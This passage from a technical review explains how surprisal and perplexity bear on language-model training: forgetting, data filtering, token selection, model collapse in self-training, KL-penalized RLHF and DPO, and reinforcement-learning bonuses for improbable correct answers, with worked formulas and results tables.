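Differences in how far training moves the model probably explain most of the disagreement. Who writes the text matters largely because it often determines the target the model is trained toward. In *RL's Razor*, reinforcement learning could settle on any correct answer, while fine-tuning had to copy another model. Piskorz and colleagues gave on-policy and off-policy students the same teacher, and therefore the same target, and the students forgot similar amounts. In *Denser ≠ Better*, both methods used on-policy text, but training toward the more distant target caused more forgetting.

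Differences in learning rate explain some of the rest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that earlier studies of forgetting often used fixed settings or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. It cites evidence that lower rates can preserve other abilities with little loss of new learning. Shenfeld and colleagues tried several learning rates, but none below $1 \times 10^{-5}$ when fine-tuning language models. Lower rates might have narrowed the gap with reinforcement learning.

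However, Piskorz and colleagues saw almost no forgetting at that rate, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation. The teachers also differed. Shenfeld and colleagues took their mathematics solutions from DeepSeek-R1, whose writing is probably less similar to a small Qwen model's than a larger Qwen model's would be. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that solutions from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in another Qwen model.

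The evidence that distance is the common cause is incomplete. Piskorz and colleagues measured forgetting and parameter changes, but did not report the students' KL divergence from their base models. With forward KL, students at both learning rates imitated the same teacher and reached similar accuracy. If they also ended up equally far from their base models on the new task, that distance can't explain why the higher rate caused so much more forgetting.

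*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that KL divergence from the initial model reliably predicts forgetting. It varied the learning rate in reinforcement learning and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on earlier kinds of text. Larger divergence generally came with more forgetting in models with 1.2 billion parameters, but two Qwen3 models showed no consistent link.

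Part of the difficulty may be that researchers measure distance on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL divergence on the old task's prompts limits forgetting. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the divergence over whole responses is 0.02 nats, the average reward on the old task can fall by at most 0.1. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee, and a high learning rate could change answers on the old task without moving answers on the new one much further.

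An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same student with each of two equally accurate teachers. One teacher would be a copy of the student after reinforcement learning, so its answers would lie close to the student's prior. The other would come from a different model family. With each teacher, the student would train on its own text in some runs and on the teacher's text in others, at learning rates ranging down to the point where it stopped learning. The researchers would measure KL divergence from the base model on new and old prompts, compare students with equal accuracy on the new task, and repeat the experiment on several tasks.

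If distance is the common cause, forgetting should follow one curve against KL divergence, whatever the teacher, the source of the text or the learning rate. If on-policy text has a benefit of its own, students that wrote their own text should forget less at the same distance. If each task has a different curve, the choice of task explains part of the disagreement. And if high learning rates cause more forgetting among students matched for distance on new prompts, but not among students matched for distance on old prompts, the extra forgetting comes from spillover.

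## Filtering and self-training: when to keep surprising text and when to drop it

Surprisal can also help a developer decide which text to train on. Some filters discard the text with the highest surprisal, and others keep exactly that text. Both can make sense, because high-surprisal text may be garbled or may be something the model hasn't learned yet.

### Low, middle and high perplexity

An early use of perplexity was to clean up web pages. The CCNet data pipeline (2020) ranked pages by their perplexity under a small language model trained on Wikipedia. Pages with low perplexity read somewhat like an encyclopaedia, while those with high perplexity include a lot of broken text. Developers still filter this way. *LegalOne* (2026), a paper on a family of language models for Chinese law, reports that high-perplexity text tended to be poor quality. The developers scored each document with a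 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and dropped those with a perplexity above 30.

Text with very low perplexity may not be worth keeping either. *SynthCoder* (2025), a paper on code completion models, points out that the model has probably mastered such text already, while text with very high perplexity contains more errors. Both points favor keeping text with mid-range perplexity. A developer who has removed the errors in some other way might prefer high-perplexity text, because the model has the most to learn from it.

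Recent tests give little support for using perplexity to measure how useful training data is. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared the perplexity of code samples with estimates of how much each sample helps on programming benchmarks. Samples with very low or very high perplexity often looked slightly more useful than those in the middle, but the differences were tiny and the pattern varied between benchmarks. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) filtered documents without a language model, using the mean and standard deviation of how common each document's tokens are in the whole corpus. Their filter had the highest average score across 20 benchmarks and ran more than 1,000 times faster than perplexity filtering. Much of what a perplexity filter catches may therefore be odd vocabulary, which token counts can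 also detect.

For instruction data, the prompt offers another way to judge surprise. A score from 2023, instruction-following difficulty, divides a response's perplexity given the prompt by its perplexity without the prompt:

$$\mathrm{IFD} = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

If a response has a perplexity of 8 on its own and 4 after the prompt, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means that the prompt hardly helps the model predict the response. Developers who use the score treat such examples as difficult and keep them. However, a response that has nothing to do with its prompt also scores near 1. (The logarithm of the score is the log-probability contrast per token with its sign reversed, where the prompt is the added context.)

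### Reducible loss

None of these scores shows whether the model could learn the surprising part. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use a second model to find out. They train a small reference model on trusted data and subtract its loss on an example from the current model's loss:

$$\text{reducible loss} = L_{\text{current}}(y \mid x) - L_{\text{reference}}(y \mid x)$$

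For text, both losses are average surprisals. The table shows how the score would treat three invented examples.

| Text | Current model's loss (nats) | Reference model's loss (nats) | Reducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear explanation of an unfamiliar method | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Page of scrambled characters | 4.6 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| Well-known software licence | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A filter that keeps the text with the highest loss would choose the scrambled page first, and one that keeps the text with the lowest loss would choose the licence. Scoring by reducible loss favours the explanation, because a model trained on good data can predict it but the current model can't.

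The formula identifies the example that would most reduce the current model's loss on the trusted data. By Bayes' rule, for an ideal Bayesian learner, learning an example makes the trusted data more likely by the same factor as learning the trusted data makes the example more likely. The second effect is much easier to estimate, because one reference model trained on the trusted data works for every example. Strictly, the reference model should also have seen everything the current model has, but Mindermann and colleagues found that the trusted data alone worked well.

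Most tests of the method used images. On a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, it took one eighteenth as many training steps as ordinary training and reached 2% higher final accuracy. In tests with some labels deliberately corrupted, the examples with the highest loss were mostly corrupted ones.

The method depends heavily on the trusted data. A good text on a subject missing from the trusted data has a high loss under both models, so it scores as badly as noise. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) applies the same idea to language models, again with a small model as the reference.

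### Selecting individual tokens

Since surprisal varies so much within a text, later methods choose individual tokens. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first of these for language models, Rho-1, which computes every token's reducible loss and trains only on the tokens that score highest. Its developers had tracked each token's loss while they continued training a model. The loss stayed high or rose on some tokens, which suggests noise, and was low from the start on others. They wanted to train on the rest, whose loss starts high and then falls.

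Qin and colleagues compare the current model with an earlier version of itself, so they don't need a reference model. They favour tokens whose probability has already risen and tokens that draw heavily on the prompt, as measured by the model's attention. In models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, this beat training on all tokens by up to 4.3%. At the start of training the two versions are identical, so comparing them can't yet guide the selection.

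*ProFit* uses only the current model and masks the tokens to which that model gives a low probability, on the reasoning that most of them are replaceable phrasing. When Gemini 3 Pro sorted the tokens of reference answers into essential and replaceable, most of the low-probability ones were replaceable. Training only on the improbable tokens gave worse results than training on all tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples.

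| Model | Before training | All tokens | Probable tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.7% | 28.5% | 31.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9% | 41.4% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.1% | 51.2% | 58.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 26.7% | 27.0% |

Masking helped the Qwen models much more than the other two. For Qwen3-4B, over 90% of masking's advantage came from grade-school mathematics and instruction following. The model solved 82.5% of the mathematics problems before training. Training on all tokens reduced this to 55.4%, while masking raised it to 87.6%. Masking therefore helped largely by keeping fine-tuning from damaging a skill the model already had, as in the earlier experiments on retained abilities.

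*ESLM* (2025) instead selects the tokens with the highest loss or entropy during pre-training, on the grounds that the model learns more from rare and ambiguous tokens. The stage of training may explain the difference, because a model in pre-training still lacks most of the skills that masking would protect.

Fine-tuning methods also differ in which tokens they mask. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) masks tokens where the model is very uncertain or has moved far from a reference model, so that the model's outputs stay varied enough for later reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), an overview of such methods, describes one that masks easy tokens instead, because models learn them too early and then generalize less well.

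Token selection also saves little compute, far less than dropping whole documents. *Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the model still has to process the whole text, including the tokens it won't learn from.

### When to keep hard examples

The best choice also depends on how much data there is and how accurate it is. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analyze this for a classifier that separates points into two groups with a straight boundary, using a filter that ranks points as harder the closer they are to its own boundary. They prove that when data is plentiful and the filter is accurate, the filter should keep the hardest points if the labels are right and the easiest points if the labels come from a flawed rule.

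In one set of simulations, keeping only hard points beat training on everything in only one of four situations, when data was plentiful and the labels were accurate. *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that keeping hard examples is best when there are many examples relative to the number of input dimensions, and that keeping easy ones is best when there are few.

Dohmatob and colleagues use their theory to explain conflicting results in competition mathematics. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 selected problems gave 56.7% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for training on all 59,000 problems they were selected from. On the hardest test problems, though, more data generally helped, and accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that the model was already good at most of the problems but weak on the hardest ones. The explanation is plausible,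 but the results come from several datasets, so more than the amount of data changed.

With enough compute, filtering may not help. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on 670 million tokens of raw web text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the raw text. Adding documents made of random letter strings, which are about as surprising as text can be, hurt a model with 15 million parameters but did less harm as models grew. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped larger models in most cases.

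None of the five filters used perplexity, and the strictest left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on the same text many times. The result therefore applies when compute is plentiful and text is scarce. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all of a 240-trillion-token collection could become the best option at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations.

### Accuracy before memorization

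When a program can check the answers to training problems, a developer can also measure a problem's difficulty by whether the model solves it. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?*, combine this with perplexity. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on mathematics problems with written solutions, and sampled the models' answers to those problems after each pass through the data. A written solution counts as memorized once its perplexity falls below a threshold. The problem's pre-memorization accuracy is the highest accuracy the model reaches on it before that point, or the model's current accuracy on it if that is lower.

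Suppose a solution counts as memorized once its perplexity falls below 1.2. After the first pass through the training data, a model solves a problem 40% of the time, and the written solution has a perplexity of 1.8. After the second pass, the model solves it 70% of the time, and the perplexity is 1.4. After the third, the model is always right, but the perplexity is 1.05, so the model's pre-memorization accuracy on this problem is 70%. If it had solved the problem only 10% and then 20% of the time before the third pass, its pre-memorization accuracy would be 20%. Training accuracy ends at 100% in both cases, but in the second the model has probably just learned to copy the solution.

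Averaged over the training set, this measure explained 88% to 97% of the variation in accuracy on new problems, depending on the model and dataset. The runs differed in learning rate, dataset size and number of passes. Ordinary training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, because runs with nearly perfect training accuracy had very different test results. Kang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best fit, but a threshold set on one to three runs also worked for the other runs.

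Pre-memorization accuracy also identified problems that the model had learned badly. When the answer started with a harmless phrase such as "First", the model's accuracy dropped most on problems that scored low on this measure.

They then used pre-memorization accuracy to choose new data. They had a GPT model rephrase problems that scored below 75%, added the rephrased problems to the training set and retrained the model, five times in all. To reach the same test accuracy, random selection needed twice as much data on grade-school problems and 1.5 times as much on harder ones. The method also beat selecting data by instruction-following difficulty or by simple difficulty ratings.

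Hard examples were therefore more useful here, if "hard" means that the model could not solve the problem before memorizing the solution. Perplexity alone doesn't show this, since a written solution may have high perplexity only because the model would solve the problem another way. However, a developer has to run the training once to measure this kind of difficulty.

### Why repeated self-training narrows a model

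The choice of text matters even more when a model trains repeatedly on its own output, because each round changes the text used in the next. Over many rounds, the text becomes repetitive and loses rare patterns, which researchers call model collapse. The updates from a model's own samples cancel out on average, but each round uses only one finite set of samples, so the updates in that round may not cancel.

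Suppose that in each generation, someone samples $n$ tokens from a model and trains the next model to match their frequencies exactly. Every token's expected probability stays the same. But a token that happens not to appear in the sample gets a probability of zero, and can never return. One measure of diversity, $D$, is the chance that two tokens drawn from the model differ:

$$D = 1 - \sum_v p_v^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D_{\text{next}}] = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\Big) D$$

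With 100 samples per generation, the expected diversity falls by 1% each time, leaving 37% after 100 generations. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation. Larger samples slow the loss but don't stop it.

A low sampling temperature narrows the model much faster. In the earlier three-token example, training each new model to match samples drawn at a temperature of 0.6 would raise the most likely token's probability from 0.90 to 0.998 in two generations, even with unlimited samples.

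Gradient descent adds another source of drift. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, define forgetting as an average change in a learner's predictions when it updates on data it has generated itself. They prove that an exact Bayesian learner doesn't forget in this sense, and find that neural networks trained by gradient descent do. This is consistent with the score function identity, which covers only the average change in the parameters. Predictions depend nonlinearly on the parameters, so random parameter changes that average to zero can still shift the average prediction. The definition covers drift in any direction, so it doesn't explain why the text becomes narrower.

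### Surplexity filtering

If collapse comes from training on text that the model already expects, more surprising text might prevent it. Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning by Surprise*, using a method that later work calls surplexity filtering. They first reproduced the collapse by having Llama 2 7B continue 1,000 human-written openings, fine-tuning it on the results and repeating this for ten rounds. The opening made up half of each 128-token document. The diversity of the model's words, measured by their entropy, fell by about 7.5%, and its accuracy at choosing sensible endings for short passages fell by about 23%. The sampling may have contributed, because it used a temperature of 0.6 and cut off unlikely tokens.

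The filter ranks a pool of documents by their perplexity under the current model and trains on the top 1,000. The pool contained 15,000 human-written documents and everything the models had generated so far. With the filter, the model's word choice stayed about as diverse as when it trained on random human text, and its accuracy on the endings was slightly higher. Its predictions were also less concentrated on a few tokens than under any other strategy tested. Three other models gave similar results.

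Nearly all of the selected documents were human-written, so the filter may have worked mainly by finding human text. That would still be useful, since the filter needs no labels, but it wouldn't show that surprise itself prevents collapse. Another experiment gives better evidence. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 generated documents into ten groups by perplexity and fine-tuned a separate copy of the original model on each group. The less surprising the group, the more concentrated the model's predictions became, and the same was true for human-written documents. However, the experiment covered only one round of training, and the groups may have differed in ways other than perplexity.

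The filter's choices also show how much the same document's score can change as the model's prior changes. After a round of training mostly on news articles, such articles were less surprising to the model, so the filter selected more scientific abstracts in the next round. It then switched back to news articles.

The theory from Dohmatob and colleagues instead favours keeping easy examples. They treat a model that trains on its own output as a source of flawed labels, so easy examples are safer. Keeping them limits the spread of errors, whereas keeping surprising examples limits the loss of variety.

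### A test without human text

In October 2026, Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tested filters on a pool with no human text at all. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 80 documents on 40 topics and trained on 40 of them. The resulting model wrote the next 80, and this continued for six generations. One series of models trained on randomly chosen documents, and another on the documents with the highest average entropy under the model. For the remaining series, Mitchell ranked documents by a formula that needs only the text:

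$$\hat{H}_K = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and $\Lambda_i$ is the length of the shortest phrase starting at word $i$ that has not appeared earlier in the document. Repetition makes these phrases longer and lowers the score. In a document of 1,500 words, an average phrase length of 3 gives a score of about 3.5 bits per word, and an average of 13 gives 0.8.

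The table shows the results in the sixth generation. The last three rows give changes relative to random selection.

| Measure | Random selection | Model-based filter | Text-only filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text entropy (bits per word) | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
| Distinct three-word phrases | – | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | – | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated four-word phrases | – | −3% | −19% |

All of the text-only filter's improvements were statistically significant, while the model-based filter significantly improved only text entropy. Mitchell attributes this failure to the loss of differences between documents. The standard deviation of their entropy scores fell from 2.17 to 0.13 after one round of training, so the ranking became almost random. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern.

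The model-based filter did increase diversity between documents, which scored 0.060 on a standard measure of overlap, compared with 0.075 for random selection and 0.086 for the text-only filter. The text-only filter made each document less repetitive but made the documents more similar to one another. The model's common-sense accuracy fell from 72.9% to about 65% in every series, so neither filter prevented the decline.

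These results don't directly contradict those of Gambetta and colleagues, partly because the scores differ. Gambetta and colleagues rank documents by perplexity, which depends on the tokens that occur in the text. Mitchell describes surplexity as a product of surprise and perplexity, but filters by average entropy, which covers every token the model might have written. (Mitchell also calculated surplexity itself and found that its spread shrank about tenfold, but did not use it as a filter.)

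Mitchell's experiment used text that a model had just sampled at a temperature of 1. For such text, surprisal and entropy are equal on average, so it should matter little which one is used as the score. They can differ much more for human text, which contains confident conflicts. Mitchell's result is therefore much less informative about a pool that includes human writing than about a closed loop of generated text.

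Neither study settles the question. Mitchell trained only one series of models per filter at each model size. The 80 final documents in a series all come from the same model, so the significance tests show that these particular models differ, but not how much two series with the same filter would differ by chance. A nonsignificant 7% improvement could also be a real but modest benefit. Gambetta and colleagues repeated each configuration three times and used more documents, but their ten-round comparison can't separate the effect of surprise from the effect of human authorship. A better test would train many series of models with each filter, rank the documents by perplexity itself, and vary the share of human text in the pool.

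## Rewards that penalize or pay for departing from the model's prior

Reinforcement learning also trains a model repeatedly on its own text, but a reward determines which samples become more likely. When the reward comes from human preferences, developers usually penalize the model for moving away from its base model. Since 2025, several groups have instead given models extra reward for correct answers that the models rarely produce.

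### The KL penalty and its optimum

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons to hold it near the base model. The reward model is only accurate on text like the text it learned from, and an unconstrained model may settle on a few high-scoring answers. Training therefore maximizes

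$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, a response loses $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$ from its reward, so it costs more the further training has raised its probability.

To find the optimum, fix a prompt and treat the probabilities $\pi(y)$ as free numbers that must add up to one. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition, as in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), setting the derivative to zero gives

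$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response's base probability is multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. (Separate parts of a reward add up in the exponent, so a developer can remove the incentive for one concept by subtracting a score for it, as Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anatomy of Post-Training*.)

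Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. One has a prior of 0.01 and a reward of 1, and the other has a prior of 0.99 and a reward of 0.

| $\beta$ | Multiplier for the first response | Its final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60.0% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

One unit of reward offsets $1/\beta$ nats of surprisal. The first response has 4.6 nats more surprisal than the other, so it becomes the more likely of the two once $\beta$ falls below about 0.22. If its prior probability were 0.0001, its probability at $\beta = 0.2$ would be only 1.5%.

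Two responses with the same reward have equal multipliers, so the ratio of their probabilities stays what it was in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the earlier example of two correct answers with priors of 0.3 and 0.1, the first stays three times as likely as the second. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) emphasize this effect in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* because rewards for checkable tasks are often just 1 or 0.

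### The implicit reward

Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared. This leaves $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. In the example with $\beta = 0.2$, the first response's probability rose from 0.01 to 0.60, so its implicit reward is 0.82. The second response's probability fell from 0.99 to 0.40, so its implicit reward is −0.18. The difference is 1, the same as the gap between the original rewards.

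DPO uses this to do without a separate reward model. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r^+ - r^-)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$, and substitutes the implicit rewards. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\Big)$$

The loss depends on how far training has shifted the probabilities of the two responses, not on how likely they were at the start, although their surprisal still affects the gradient. Every pair therefore starts with an implicit reward difference of zero. As training proceeds, pairs that the implicit reward misranks get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

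### Why training favours answers that were already likely

Reinforcement learning can only reward the answers a model samples, and an answer with a probability of 0.001 has about a 3% chance of appearing in 32 attempts.

In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyze a simplified case in which a developer samples answers once from the base model, gives the correct ones a reward of 1, and gives every other answer 0, including correct answers that weren't sampled. They prove that the more probable a correct answer is, the more likely it is to be reinforced, and that if the samples include every correct answer, each gains probability in proportion to its prior. The first effect does more damage. Suppose two correct answers have priors of 30% and 10%, all other answers are wrong, and $\beta$ is 0.2. If the samples include both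 correct answers, their probabilities rise to 74% and 25%. If the samples include only the first, its probability rises to 98% and the second's falls to 0.2%.

Training can favor common answers over rare ones even when the model samples the rare ones. He, Fried and Welleck (2025) measured this in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, using theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, with 32 attempts at each, and tested it on 200 others. Their main measure was pass@N, the share of theorems for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. GRPO clearly raised pass@N for N up to 16, but at large N, up to 512, the trained model did worse than the original.

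To find out why, He and colleagues took the first 800 training problems and ranked the 32 attempts at each by their probability under the original model. They then counted how often training had made the correct proofs at each rank more likely. Training often raised the probability of the most likely correct proofs but almost never that of the least likely. They call this rank bias.

It hurts most when many attempts are allowed. If a model solves a theorem half the time, raising its success rate by a fifth lifts pass@1 from 50% to 60% but leaves pass@512 at practically 100%. If it succeeds once in 512 attempts, the same relative increase barely changes pass@1 but lifts pass@512 from 63% to 70%.

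He and colleagues note that GRPO's objective does not itself favour likely proofs, and they suspect that the optimizer introduces the bias towards them. A small calculation shows one way this bias can arise. Suppose a model gives a common correct answer a probability of 0.70, a rare correct answer 0.01 and a wrong answer 0.29, and correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. If training could adjust the logit of each whole answer independently, one step with a learning rate of 1 would change each logit, on average, by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The changes are +0.203, +0.003 and −0.206, which raise the common answer's probability to 0.78 and lower the rare one's to 0.0091. A sample of the rare answer raises its own logit more than a sample of the common answer does, because its residual (one minus its probability) is larger,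 but the model samples the common answer 70 times as often.

### A bonus for improbable proofs

He and colleagues countered the bias by reducing the reward for likely proofs:

$$r_i = R_i\Big(1 - 0.25\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\Big)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a correct proof and 0 otherwise, $G$ is the number of attempts, and rank 1 is the attempt most probable under the current model. With 32 attempts, a correct proof earns 0.76 if it is the most probable attempt and 1 if it is the least probable. Training skips groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, so the bonus is never the only source of differences in reward within a group. But if nearly all attempts succeed, 0.76 is below the group's average, and training makes the most probable proof less likely even though it is correct.

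They also tried taking more gradient steps on each batch. GRPO stops rewarding a response once its probability has risen by a set ratio, so after the likely proofs reach that limit, later steps train on the rare ones. Each extra step added about 70 seconds to a batch that otherwise took roughly 190 seconds.

The table shows how many of the 9,600 training theorems each version solved during a single pass, when every theorem was still new to it.

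| Version | $\beta$ | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO, two steps per batch | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO, three steps per batch | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Bonus | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Bonus, two steps per batch | 0.10 | 8,065 |

On the test theorems, the bonus substantially raised pass@N for large N and slightly lowered it for one or two attempts. The versions with the bonus also had a stronger KL penalty, but a control run suggests the penalty was not responsible for the gain at large N. Raising $\beta$ alone stopped pass@N from deteriorating but did not lift it much above the original model's, and improbable proofs still gained little.

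In a larger run on 11,000 theorems, the model trained with the bonus and two steps per batch reached a pass@128 of 88.8% on the test theorems, compared with 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learned version and 83.1% for the model both started from. On the standard benchmark miniF2F, it scored 50.6% and DeepSeek's version scored 51.2%. Its gaps to DeepSeek's version on both tests are about the size of the measurement error.

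### What counts as novel

Later methods keep the idea but measure novelty differently. Bamba, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *XRPO*, use the average log-probability per token under the current model, $s(y)$. If $\bar{s}$ is the average of $s$ over all attempts at a problem and $A$ is the attempt's ordinary GRPO grade, a correct attempt gains

$$\min\big\{\max\{2.5\,(1 - e^{s(y) - \bar{s}}),\, 0\},\; 0.5\,A\big\}$$

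An attempt whose average surprisal is 0.1 nats above the group's gets a bonus of 0.24 or half its ordinary grade, whichever is smaller. On three mathematics competitions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 35.1% with XRPO and 33.2% with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that works with the probabilities of whole responses. With a majority vote over 32 attempts, the scores were 45.6% and 41.1%. The bonus accounts for only part of the gain, because XRPO also gives uncertain problems more attempts and shows the model solved examples when it keeps failing. Removing the bonus lowered single-attempt accuracy by 3.5%.

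A solution can have a low sequence probability because of its wording, even if its approach is common. Two solutions to $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ may both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how they write out the steps, while a solution that uses factoring takes a different approach. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a larger language model to sort eight attempts at each problem by strategy. It then divides each attempt's grade by $f^\alpha$, where $f$ is the number of attempts that share its strategy and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$, five correct attempts with the same strategy together count as much as one correct attempt with a unique strategy. The division also applies to wrong attempts, so a wrong attempt with a common strategy gets a lighter penalty than one with a rare strategy.

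Qwen2.5-7B's pass@k on AIME competition problems, averaged over all budgets from 1 to 64 attempts, was 13.1% before reinforcement learning, 11.6% after ordinary GRPO and 16.0% with the strategy weights. In a separate comparison on 20 problems with human write-ups, the correct solutions among 32 attempts by the model trained with the strategy weights covered more of the human methods than the original model's did on four problems, and equally many on the other 16. This comparison did not include a model trained with ordinary GRPO. The method depends on the judge, which adds computation and may sort attempts wrongly.

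Both of these measures change as the model learns. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, score novelty under a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. Their responses ran to about 25,000 tokens, most of them highly predictable, so average surprisal hardly differed between attempts. They instead averaged the 100 highest token surprisals in each response, which made the differences 10 to 15 times larger. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this score $s$ among the correct attempts at a problem, each correct attempt's reward changes by

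$$0.1 \cdot \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{s - \mu}{\sigma},\, -2,\, 2\Big)$$

An unusually predictable correct attempt can therefore lose up to 0.2, and an unusually surprising one can gain as much.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model only on logic puzzles and tested it on 100 hard olympiad mathematics problems. With 32 attempts at each problem, it solved 23% after supervised fine-tuning on puzzles, 29% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 36% with the bonus. With one attempt, all three scores were about 3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning had made the model propose tentative ideas 70% less often and abandon approaches 80% less often. The bonus largely restored both habits. But its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning is only seven problems from one pair of runs, and the checkpoint used from the bonus run was the one that did best on mathematics.

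*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures novelty by how far a correct answer's embedding lies from those of other answers to the same problem. The novelty bonus alone raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.1% to 51.1% with one attempt, and from 66.4% to 70.6% with sixteen. Nobody has yet compared all these measures on the same model and problems, so it is unclear which works best.

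### Why the bonus usually goes only to correct answers

If a developer adds $-\gamma \log \pi_0(y)$, the answer's surprisal times a constant, to every reward, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1 - \gamma/\beta}\; e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

At $\gamma = \beta$ the prior drops out. With $\beta = 0.2$, a correct answer would then be 148 times as likely as any single wrong one, but there are vastly more than 148 wrong texts for each correct one, so the model would mostly write nonsense. Bamba and colleagues raise a similar practical concern, that rewarding improbable failures amplifies noise and can destabilize training.

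Smaller bonuses for all answers can still do harm. Gai and colleagues tested a bonus for entropy in general and examined how its effect related to the number of different correct solutions per problem. In Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
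| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

Variety helped only where there were many correct solutions. The paper's method adds a multiple of surprisal to the grade of correct answers and subtracts a multiple from the grade of wrong ones. In tests on mathematics, it beat GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points on pass@1 and by 0.5 to 6.7 points on pass@64.

GX-Chen and colleagues choose the size of the bonus so that all good answers end up equally likely. They pick a good answer with a high prior as an anchor and raise the reward of every other good answer by $\beta$ times the difference between its surprisal and the anchor's. If the anchor has a prior of 0.3, another good answer has a prior of 0.1, and $\beta = 0.2$, the second answer's reward rises by 0.22. The method increased variety without lowering quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

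### When the penalty or the bonus does harm

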